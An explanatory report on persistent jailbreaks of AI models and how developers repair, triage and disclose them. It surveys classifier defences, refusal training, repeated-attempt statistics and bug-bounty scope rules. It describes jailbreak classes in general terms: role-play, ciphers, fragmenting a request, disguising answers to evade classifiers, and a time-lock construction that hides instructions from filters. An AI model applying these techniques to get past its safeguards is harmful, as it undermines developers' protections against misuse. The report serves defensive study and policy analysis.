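# Persistent jailbreaks in AI systems: how developers decide what to fix, what to leave and what to disclose

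## What a persistent jailbreak is and how flaw reports are handled

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Safeguards are measures a developer takes against misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or watching for patterns of abuse. Researchers and ordinary users keep finding new jailbreaks, and some of them report these to the developer. Some jailbreaks stop working after one repair, but persistent ones return in new variants after each repair or reappear in the next model. The developer then has to decide whether to try another repair or leave the weakness in place, and whether to warn anyone else about it.

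The procedures for handling such reports come from software security, where companies have accepted flaw reports from outsiders for decades. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. AI developers have borrowed much of the vocabulary and some of the procedures, though these only partly work for AI systems.

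### The safeguards around a deployed model

Claude Fable 5, which the developer Anthropic released in June 2026, is a useful example because the company published a fairly full account of its safeguards. The main concern was cyberattacks, since the underlying model is very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The safeguards Anthropic lists are access controls, safety training, safety classifiers and offline monitoring. Access controls limit who can use a model. Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners. Safety training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. A safety classifier is a separate AI system, usually a smaller one, that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. In offline monitoring, the developer reviews past use for signs of misuse. No layer is sufficient alone, and the hope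 is that an attacker who gets past one will be stopped by another.

Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, which are called false positives. Much of the difficulty in cybersecurity is that defenders and attackers can make the same request, since both scan code for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It calls these blocked requests a "safety margin". For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch and accepted that users would be frustrated. The margin also matters when judging jailbreaks, because a prompt can get past the classifier and still reach only something harmless that the margin had blocked.

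### Narrow, universal and persistent jailbreaks

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a short analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a jailbreak as extra text wrapped around a forbidden request that tricks the system into answering. The best-known early case, "Do Anything Now", dates from the first months of ChatGPT. Users could add it to almost any request, whether about hacking, weapons or sexual content. It was therefore a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one or a few behaviours.

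Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which enters the safety margin or goes slightly past it but never reaches the core harmful behaviours. At the end of June 2026, the company put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in this category. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and a few days earlier CNAS had described the severity of the most prominent case as contested.

"Universal" is also used for jailbreaks of different breadth. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* applies the word to a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. The think tank CNAS proposes a scale that runs from one prompt, through many prompts in one domain, to many prompts across several domains. A technique that unblocked all hacking capabilities and nothing else would be universal in Anthropic's usage but in the middle of CNAS's scale.

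A jailbreak class is a family of jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness, so blocking one leaves others working. A class is persistent if new variants keep working after fixes or across model versions. With role-play jailbreaks, for example, a developer blocks one script that asks the model to play a character without rules, and somebody writes a different character. Persistence is separate from how much a jailbreak unblocks, so a very narrow jailbreak can belong to a persistent class, and a single fix can permanently stop a universal one.

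Repairs differ in the same way. An instance fix blocks one reported technique, and a class fix removes or blocks the whole family. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier in response and reports that it blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, not to variants that nobody has submitted. Class fixes are harder to achieve because a model learns the line between allowed and forbidden requests from examples and never learns it exactly.

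Jailbreaks differ from prompt injection, though people often confuse them because both use words to make a model misbehave. Prompt injection is hostile text in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, that the system then obeys against its user's interest. The person typing is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, has an entry for a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and manage code. An attacker could use the flaw to extract the contents of someone's private issue (a discussion ticket attached to a project). A researcher reported it, and the entry lists the affected versions and the release that fixes it in each version line. This is a vulnerability in the traditional sense because the flaw let private data cross a security boundary, a line between levels of trust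 that a vendor promises to defend. It is much less clear whether a jailbreak crosses such a boundary.

### The ordinary life of a software flaw

The process for handling an ordinary software flaw starts when somebody outside the company finds it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The finder writes to the vendor, the organisation that makes or maintains the product. The vendor's analysts check whether the report is accurate and rank it against other pending work, a step practitioners call triage. Many reports are dropped at this point because nobody can reproduce the problem or the vendor already has a fix on the way. For the rest, engineers write and test a patch, and the vendor publishes an advisory describing the flaw and the remedy. Customers' machines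 remain vulnerable until they install the patch.

In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. They ask vendors to acknowledge a report within a specified time, such as two to three business days, and to keep reports apart from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them. They also recommend letting the researcher check the patch. The advisory should name the affected versions, the root cause, the severity and any sign that attackers are already using the flaw, and nobody should have to log in to read it. The agencies ask engineers to look for other flaws of the same class, and companies to notify senior leadership when a class keeps recurring. Recurring classes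 are not new in software, but the agencies expect a company to draw up a plan to eliminate them.

People have long argued about when to tell the public about a flaw. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the details at once, whether or not a patch exists. Users can then take precautions and the vendor has a strong reason to hurry, but attackers can read the details too. CERT/CC warns that announcing a problem without a remedy can give adversaries the advantage until there is one. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period of secrecy, called an embargo. CISA points out that someone else may find the flaw independently during an embargo, and that each additional party who knows about it makes a leak more likely. The agency also discourages silent fixes, in which a vendor repairs a flaw without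 mentioning it, because customers are less likely to install a patch if they don't know what it is for.

Several institutions have grown up around this process:

- A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. CISA suggests vendors consider one, and warns them to check that an outside operator's terms do not gag researchers through non-disclosure agreements.
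- A coordinator is a third party that helps when a vendor does not answer, when vendor and finder disagree, or when one flaw affects many vendors. CERT/CC does this work, and so does the American agency, which aims for everyone involved to publish simultaneously, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.
- The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly disclosed flaw a unique identifier, so that people in different organisations can be sure they are discussing the same one. It grew by 48,171 entries in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

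Vendors themselves assign many CVE identifiers, which might let them keep flaws in their own products off the public record. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) partly limit this. The vendor normally gets the first chance to assign an identifier, but if a flaw is already public and the vendor declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a body higher up in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists. The rules also recommend assigning an identifier whether or not a fix is available, so a flaw can have a public record even if its vendor never repairs it.

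### Where the comparison with software strains

NIST, the US standards institute, still shows an older CVE definition on its *Vulnerabilities* page. It describes a vulnerability as a weakness in computational logic, such as code, and adds that the remedy typically involves changing the code. A jailbreak has no faulty line of code to replace. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists retraining the model, modifying its architecture or redefining its purpose as alternatives. A developer can also add a classifier, as Anthropic did. An early report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that patches for machine learning systems often fix the flaw only partly, and cost money or reduce performance. The extra false positives after the Fable 5 repair fit that description. The same report judged attacks on such systems too brittle to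 pose much practical threat. That judgment now looks outdated, since by June 2026 the US government took one reported jailbreak seriously enough to restrict access to a commercial model.

Model outputs also vary from run to run. The same prompt may fail nine times and work on the tenth, so reproducing a jailbreak means measuring a rate, and someone has to decide what rate matters. Cattell and colleagues observe that machine learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and that everyone expects them to make some mistakes. In their example of a spam filter, a report that the filter missed one email is of little use, but a report with an easy recipe for getting past it is valuable. They also allow that some failures are unacceptable even once. Developers therefore have to judge reports case by case, which gives them wide discretion, including the ability to reject a valid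 report on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot verify.

Flaw reports are even harder to verify when the developer hosts the model. A researcher who finds a bug in an installed program can keep the old copy and demonstrate the bug years later. Most people use AI models through the developer's servers, where they cannot see which version they are using and may be unable to reproduce a flaw once the developer changes something.

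A vendor and its customers both want an ordinary flaw fixed, but the person who jailbreaks a model is often a customer, and the people at risk may never have used the product. Customers of a hosted model also have no patch to install, because the developer changes the service for everyone. This weakens one of the usual reasons for publishing an advisory, that customers must act on it, although businesses that build on the model may still need to protect themselves.

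### Vulnerability or flaw

The current CVE definition first describes a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality (exposing secrets), integrity (tampering with data or systems) or availability (stopping a service). It then describes a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

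NVIDIA, the chip maker, holds that adversarial prompts look like vulnerabilities but do not fit the CVE definition. A chatbot that explains how to write malware, for example, has leaked none of its developer's secrets and still runs normally. This argument relies on the part of the definition that concerns such effects. The definition also covers violations of a security policy, and one could argue that a developer's explicit ban on certain outputs is such a policy. A stronger obstacle is the CVE Program's rule that the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" should normally not count as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific hole. A safety classifier is a clear example of imperfect detection. Yet the same rules forbid anyone to decide solely on the ground that a product uses AI, and they recommend assigning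 an identifier when no clear decision is possible. US law has a wider definition, cited in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, which covers any attribute that could help defeat a security control. A jailbreak easily fits that definition if one accepts that a safeguard is a security control.

Cattell and colleagues proposed a broader term, "flaw", by which they mean "unexpected" behaviour that falls outside the intent and scope set out for a model's design. Intent means the model's stated purpose and intended uses, and scope means the boundaries of its operation, including its known limitations. The term covers biased or unfair behaviour that no security team would log as a vulnerability, as well as most jailbreaks, without any need to argue about confidentiality.

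This definition raises two problems for persistent jailbreaks. First, it requires a flaw to be "unexpected", but developers now say openly that they expect jailbreaks. The word is probably best read as meaning that the behaviour departs from the documented design, whatever staff privately predicted. Second, the developer writes the statement of intent and scope, and so sets the standard for judging its own product. The proposal includes an independent panel for disputes partly for this reason.

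A developer that receives a report of a jailbreak has to decide whether to accept it, whether to fix the weakness and whom to tell. Each decision does not determine the others. A company may accept a report, pay for it and leave the weakness alone, or reject a report as out of scope and quietly fix the problem. Non-remediation means leaving a known weakness unfixed, whether the developer announces that decision or never acts. CERT/CC describes the participants in a software case as repeatedly asking what they should do with what they know, who else needs to know what, and when. The case closes when they have nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. A case about a persistent class of jailbreaks may never close for good, because a new variant can reopen it.

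## Why a class of jailbreaks survives a fix

After accepting a report, a developer can retrain the model to refuse the technique, train a classifier to catch it, write a simple filter against it, or look for people who use it and close their accounts. Any of the first three will usually stop the exact prompt in the report, but they differ in how many related prompts they also stop. The model still has the knowledge or skill the attacker wanted after any of these fixes, so another technique may still extract it.

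### What each repair reaches

A filter, in the narrow sense, is a fixed rule that blocks any text matching a pattern. It takes almost no compute to run and engineers can see exactly what it blocks, but an attacker can often get past it by rewording the prompt. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had a language model write such patterns from one example of each of several jailbreak strategies. The patterns cut the success rate of those strategies more than fifteenfold, but did much worse once the researchers altered the strategies.

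In refusal training, the developer adds the reported prompts to the model's training data, paired with refusals. The model usually learns to refuse similar prompts too, but it is hard to predict how similar they have to be. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a sample of attack prompts against Anthropic models with different safeguards. About 16% succeeded against a version with no safety training, and about 14% against the ordinary safety-trained version. Adding a classifier on incoming prompts cut success to 2%, and adding another on the model's answers cut it to 0.5%. Most of the prompts failed even against the version with no safety training, probably because the attackers had distorted their questions so much that the answers no longer contained what they wanted. The comparison therefore concerns determined attackers, and refusal training does more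 against people who simply ask.

Developers can retrain a classifier without changing the main model. A classifier that checks the model's answers can also stop jailbreaks that nobody has reported, because very different tricks often lead to the same kind of harmful answer. Attackers usually respond by having the model disguise its answer.

Monitoring can stop someone from using a jailbreak repeatedly, though it doesn't prevent the first successful attempt, which the developer may notice only afterwards. The developer doesn't need to understand the jailbreak, because an account that triggers dozens of blocks in an afternoon is suspicious whatever its owner typed. But monitoring works only when the developer hosts the model, because someone running a downloaded model on their own computer has no account for the developer to close.

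### Why training on examples leaves gaps

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for the gaps in refusal training, and researchers still use both. The first, "competing objectives", is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, an attacker can add a harmless-looking instruction that the model can only follow by not refusing. Once an answer has begun in a cooperative tone, it is unlikely to continue with a refusal. To test this explanation, Wei and colleagues reversed the instructions in one such attack and left the rest unchanged. The model then gave no forbidden answers to any request in the set, so the instructions had made the attack work.

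The other explanation is "mismatched generalisation". A model learns many languages, codes and formats from its initial training on enormous amounts of text. Safety training uses much less data and covers fewer of them. The model may therefore answer a harmful request written in a form that it can read but that safety training did not cover.

This is why adding a reported example to the training data often produces only an instance fix. Suppose a developer learns that requests in a particular cipher get through and trains the model to refuse them. The model may learn to refuse that cipher without learning to judge the decoded request in any cipher. If it can read twenty other ciphers, the class survives. A more capable model may read even more ciphers, which is one reason Wei and colleagues doubted that making models larger would solve the problem. They argued for "safety-capability parity",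 meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Otherwise, attackers can exploit abilities that the model has and the safeguard lacks.

The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Attacks designed around the two explanations succeeded on all 32 requests in a set drawn from the developers' own safety testing, even though the developers had used such examples to improve their models. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, whether or not it was accurate. These models are long obsolete, so the success rates can't be assumed to hold for current ones. But the mechanism seems to have lasted. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence of mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model resists individually.

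### Repeated attempts

A fix that fails only occasionally can still fail an attacker's persistence test. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p after the fix, and that the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will get through at least once about 63% of the time, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

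| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a fix makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. Whether that is enough protection depends on how much effort each attempt takes. An attacker with an automated script may be able to make a thousand attempts with little effort.

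Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derived this formula and compared it with data on repeated attempts to jailbreak several well-known models, covering 159 harmful requests. The formula fitted each request well, but the average success rate across all requests rose much more slowly than it would suggest, because p differed greatly between requests and some had a tiny chance of succeeding on any one attempt. If half the requests have a p of 2% and the other half never succeed, the average p is still 1%, but the average success rate after 100 attempts is about 43% and can never exceed 50%. A developer that knows only the average rate can't tell whether a fix fails occasionally on every request or often on a few dangerous ones.

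The attempts may not be independent, in which case the formula can overstate or understate the risk. A classifier that always gives the same text the same score will keep blocking a prompt it has blocked once, so the formula overstates the risk from repeating that prompt. The formula understates the risk if the attacker learns from each refusal and improves the prompt, because p then rises during the attack. If the developer notices the attempts and strengthens the safeguard before the attack ends, p falls again.

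The measured value of p also depends on what researchers count as success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated harmful requests verbatim. The measured success rate was 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when another language model evaluated the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. The study does not rule out that some of the extra successes from repetition were incoherent text that the evaluator wrongly counted as successes. Even so, a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse the next time.

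The same arithmetic makes incoming reports hard to check. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a 2024 review of its reward programme for AI flaws, points out that staff who fail to reproduce a problem can't tell whether the report is wrong or the problem "just happens about once every hundred times". At that rate, an analyst who makes 100 attempts has a 37% chance of never seeing the problem. It takes about 300 attempts to bring this below 5%.

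Monitoring helps by limiting how many times an attacker can try. If a developer bans an account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 9.6% chance of getting through before the ban. With ten accounts, that chance rises to 63%, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts and whether the developer can link them to one person. A strict limit can also get innocent users banned. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 2,000, someone who sends 20,000 requests a year will get about ten flags, and a biologist or a security tester would probably get them much faster.

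One success in a hundred is also more useful to some attackers than to others. Someone who asks for attack code can run it to see whether it works. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice trying to build a weapon usually can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one and needs reliable help with many steps. Their simple model, meant only as an illustration, assumes that steps are independent and equally difficult. Based on their most successful tester, the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If the partial answers were useless, the attacker would complete a ten-step process correctly about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). This need for reliable help explains why Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which would give a novice dependable answers at every step.

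### Learning a class from one example

Peng and colleagues accepted that some jailbreaks will always get through, and asked how well a developer could block a whole class after seeing only a few examples. They chose six jailbreak strategies and gave the defence at least one successful example of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, a step they call "proliferation". In their best method, they trained a classifier to screen incoming prompts, using the imitations and harmless prompts. They tested it on new prompts that used the same strategies and on variants it had not seen, some of which added another layer of disguise.

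With one example per strategy, the classifier cut the jailbreak success rate more than 240-fold on the original strategies and more than 15-fold on the unseen variants, averaged over three models. In a separate comparison over both kinds of test, using the full set of imitations lowered average success from about 12% to about 1.3%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but the researchers acknowledge that the true increase may be somewhat larger because the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collection.

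These results show that a developer can sometimes turn one report into something close to a fix for the whole class. But the new classifier faced an easier test than it would in real use, because the researchers prepared the variants in advance and no attacker studied it and tried again. The researchers warn that attackers who know the method may be able to design around it. The remaining success rate also matters if an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt at every request had a 1.3% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 73% of the time. The true average would probably be lower, because some requests are harder to unblock than others.

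A rapid repair also depends on the developer discovering the jailbreak before it causes much harm. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the model has given it, even if checking every answer in real time would be too slow. Detection after the fact may work when an attacker needs a long series of answers, but it is little use when a single answer could cause a disaster.

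### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic builds its constitutional classifiers from written rules, so it doesn't have to wait for someone to report an attack. The rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, list permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The researchers translate and paraphrase these, apply known jailbreak techniques to them, and add attacks that a model generates.

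In the 2025 design, one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer while the model is writing it. At each word or piece of a word, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate is too high. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules and generates new training data.

Anthropic tested an early version through a bug bounty on HackerOne. It invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 people actively took part and spent about 4,700 hours, though the hours could be off by thousands. None of the 113 reports obtained all ten answers with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The best attempts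 mostly exploited the automatic grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing a very long answer that scored points for its length.

This early version was unusable in practice because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. The figures in the paper's summary, increases of 0.38 percentage points in refusals and 23.7% in computation, come from a later version that covered only chemical weapons. That version blocked over 95% of a large set of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers, but the human testers never attacked it. When the researchers applied the later method to the original rules, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 2025 results therefore don't show that any one system had both the resistance seen in human testing and the low refusal rate.

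Later testing found weaknesses in the 2025 design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 695,000 attempts produced 13 serious jailbreaks, meaning techniques that worked on more than five of eight target questions. Four worked on all eight. The paper describes two classes of attack on this design. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and has the model put them together. In the other, the attacker tells the model to disguise its answer so that it looks innocent to a classifier that hasn't seen the question.

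The researchers responded with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. A disguised answer is easier to recognise alongside the instructions for disguising it. This is a good example of a class fix because the new classifier has information the old one lacked, so it doesn't depend on training examples of a particular disguise.

These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may therefore get help from what is effectively a weaker model. The difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that weakens the model less.

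Reading every answer in context increased the classifiers' computation by half. The final version reduces this by first running a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the main model already computed while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines their scores. Anthropic measured refusals by running this version in the background on real traffic for a month.

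| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and convincing. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on which measurement of the older design is used. The summary compares the new design's 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the newer measurement of the older design is 0.073%. The evidence for better resistance to jailbreaks is also weaker than it looks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. This rough calculation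 treats the attempts as independent, and the two systems also guarded different models.

No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either the two-stage version or the final one. Expert testers outside the programme did find some for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this result only in a footnote, but it matters to a developer that expects skilled attackers.

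The low refusal rates may not carry over to other subjects either. Few ordinary users need detailed help with chemical or biological weapons, so a classifier can block many requests related to those topics without bothering many people. Blocking as broadly in cybersecurity would bother more people, as the extra false positives after the Fable 5 repair suggest.

### Attackers who study the defence

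The bounty tests still deserve more weight than many published evaluations of defences. Anthropic described the system to its first group of testers, told them which of their answers had passed, and usually let them try again, so they could adapt their attacks to the defence. Researchers often test a defence only against a fixed collection of old attacks, which shows little about how well it works once attackers understand it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how adaptive attacks, backed by considerable resources, bypassed twelve recent defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original evaluations of most had reported success rates near zero.

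Even if those twelve were weak, as defenders can say, better ones may not solve the problem. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some filters must fail however well anyone designs them. Their main theorem concerns filters that check prompts before they reach the model. Under certain assumptions, there are models for which an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from innocent ones.

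The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver must calculate

r^(2^t) mod n,

which is the remainder on dividing r^(2^t) by n, where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Without the primes, the only known method is to square r and take the remainder, t times in a row. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With the toy values n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times and arrives at 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16 directly. When t is in the billions, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

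The attacker in the proof encrypts a harmful instruction, using the puzzle's solution as the key. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted instruction look like random digits. A program that writes text normally chooses at random between possible words, but the attacker uses these digits to make the choices. The result reads like an innocent prompt. The model in the proof recovers the digits from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. A filter with much less computing time than the model can't solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

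### What the proof leaves possible

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers would probably accept. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a message in, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that the filter cannot see the model's internal workings. The speed assumption is realistic, since developers want filters that use little compute. Wei and colleagues warned about this kind of imbalance when they called for safeguards as sophisticated as the model.

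The main reason to doubt that the proof applies to real products is that Ball and colleagues construct a model specially for it. They accept that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that once looked like a theoretical curiosity, until a thief used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. This is a fair warning against promising that a filter is complete, but it isn't evidence that any current model can be attacked in this way. Two related theorems show that even more powerful filters can be defeated, but they assume a model that cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key.

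Another theorem covers filters on the model's answers, including filters that run for longer than the model. It applies only where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues say that an output filter is trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful. A clear set of instructions for making a weapon would be fairly easy to recognise. Their example of a harder case is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers.

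Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot achieve safety with filters outside the model. The theorems support this if safety means a guarantee that covers every possible model and prompt. A developer may reasonably settle for less, such as blocking nearly all the attacks that people actually try. The theorems also don't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, although Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted model. A filter could also read some of the model's internals, as the probe in Anthropic's 2026 system does. The main theorem doesn't directly apply to that probe, but this doesn't prove that the probe will work against a clever attacker. The theorems don't cover account bans either, because they concern single prompts and answers and don't account for how often somebody tries.

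### Whether there are too many jailbreaks to fix

In 2024, Google explained why its reward programme excluded jailbreaks. It suggested that there may be "an infinite number of possible jailbreaks for any particular model", and that fully mitigating them may be infeasible. Google has also claimed that fixing jailbreaks needs long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this second claim in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They argue that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, and that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it.

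Both sides can be right. There are infinitely many possible spam emails, but a spam filter can still block most of them because they have features in common. *Rapid Response* showed the same for jailbreaks from six known strategies. An infinite number of jailbreaks would be a serious obstacle only if they belonged to a very large number of classes that each needed a separate fix. Google doubts only that anyone can *fully* mitigate jailbreaks, and nothing in the tests of Anthropic's classifiers contradicts that.

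Barton-Cooper and Gleave also provide some evidence against their own optimism. They mention that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple, publicly available techniques. Ten techniques give 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three, so a developer that repairs reported combinations one at a time will fall behind. Training on many combinations in advance, as Anthropic does, is a better response, but it only covers techniques that somebody has already thought of. Settling the disagreement would require an estimate of how many separate classes of jailbreak work against a given model and how quickly attackers find new ones after the developer blocks the old ones, but neither Google nor its critics offer one.

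## Which jailbreak reports developers accept

Every bug bounty has scope rules, which list the products outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw the company will consider. An analyst can check a report against these rules before trying to reproduce the problem. If the rules exclude that kind of flaw, the analyst can close the report without assessing how serious or fixable it is. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all exclude jailbreaks from their main public bounties, so analysts probably close many jailbreak reports at this stage.

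An exclusion can mean that the company reads the report but doesn't pay for it, sends the finder to a different address, or doesn't want to hear about the problem at all. Google has excluded jailbreaks from its rewards since 2023, but it acknowledges that they have real negative effects and says it is constantly working on better mitigations.

### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google began offering rewards for flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023. In the first year it received more than 140 reports and paid more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that across Google's wider reward programme. Jailbreaks were out of scope throughout, and Google's 2024 review gives three reasons.

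A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who types it, which makes its effect on users hard to assess. Bounties traditionally reward people for showing what an attacker could do to somebody else's account or data, and a person who jailbreaks their own chat hasn't attacked another user. But this way of measuring harm misses anything that happens outside the product, such as harm from weapon instructions that someone obtained in their own session.

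Google also finds it hard to tell when two jailbreaks are duplicates, which matters because it pays only the first person to report a flaw. With ordinary software, engineers can usually settle this by finding the faulty code. Anthropic's public bounty rules, updated in May 2026, for instance, offer a single reward for several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause. Engineers have much more trouble telling whether two role-play prompts with different characters share a cause. A company that treats every new wording as a new flaw will pay repeatedly for the same weakness, but if it treats all role-play as one flaw, somebody who finds a really different trick will get nothing.

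A planned class fix can make duplicate reports easier to identify. Anthropic's rules mention a project to fix a group of flaws in Claude Code, a programming tool that normally asks for permission before running commands. Anthropic still accepts reports of ways to bypass the permission request, but will probably close them as duplicates if the project will fix them. It can do this because it knows roughly what the project will cover. A developer with no class fix planned for a group of jailbreaks can't sort reports this way.

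The remaining reason, that the supply of jailbreaks may be infinite, is a better argument against paying for jailbreaks than against fixing them, since a company that pays for each one couldn't predict what it would owe. All three reasons mainly concern how to run a reward programme. They don't explain why a company couldn't accept jailbreak reports without paying for them. Google seems to have partly recognised this, because it planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and help develop ways to classify them and identify duplicates.

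Google kept the exclusion in October 2025 when it replaced these rules with a dedicated reward programme for AI, announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the highest rewards are for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a major product such as Search or the Gemini app. Google also pays for attacks that leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters. Jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems are out of scope. A prompt injection that leaks someone's private data would presumably still qualify because of its effect, but a jailbreak rarely has any of the effects Google lists.

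Google tells people to report jailbreaks through the product itself, with details of the model and the context. This makes sense because, according to the 2024 review, closely related models can respond differently to the same prompt, and a problem can disappear and return as Google adjusts a model. Even with a clear video, staff may not be able to reproduce the problem.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product reporting tools and found them unsuitable for serious jailbreaks. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it offensive or unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't find out what happened to the report. A separate form for legal complaints states that submitting it does not guarantee action. Neither tool has a place to explain how a jailbreak works. Google's staff may be able to see the prompt in the conversation, but they would have to find out for themselves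 that it also works on many other requests.

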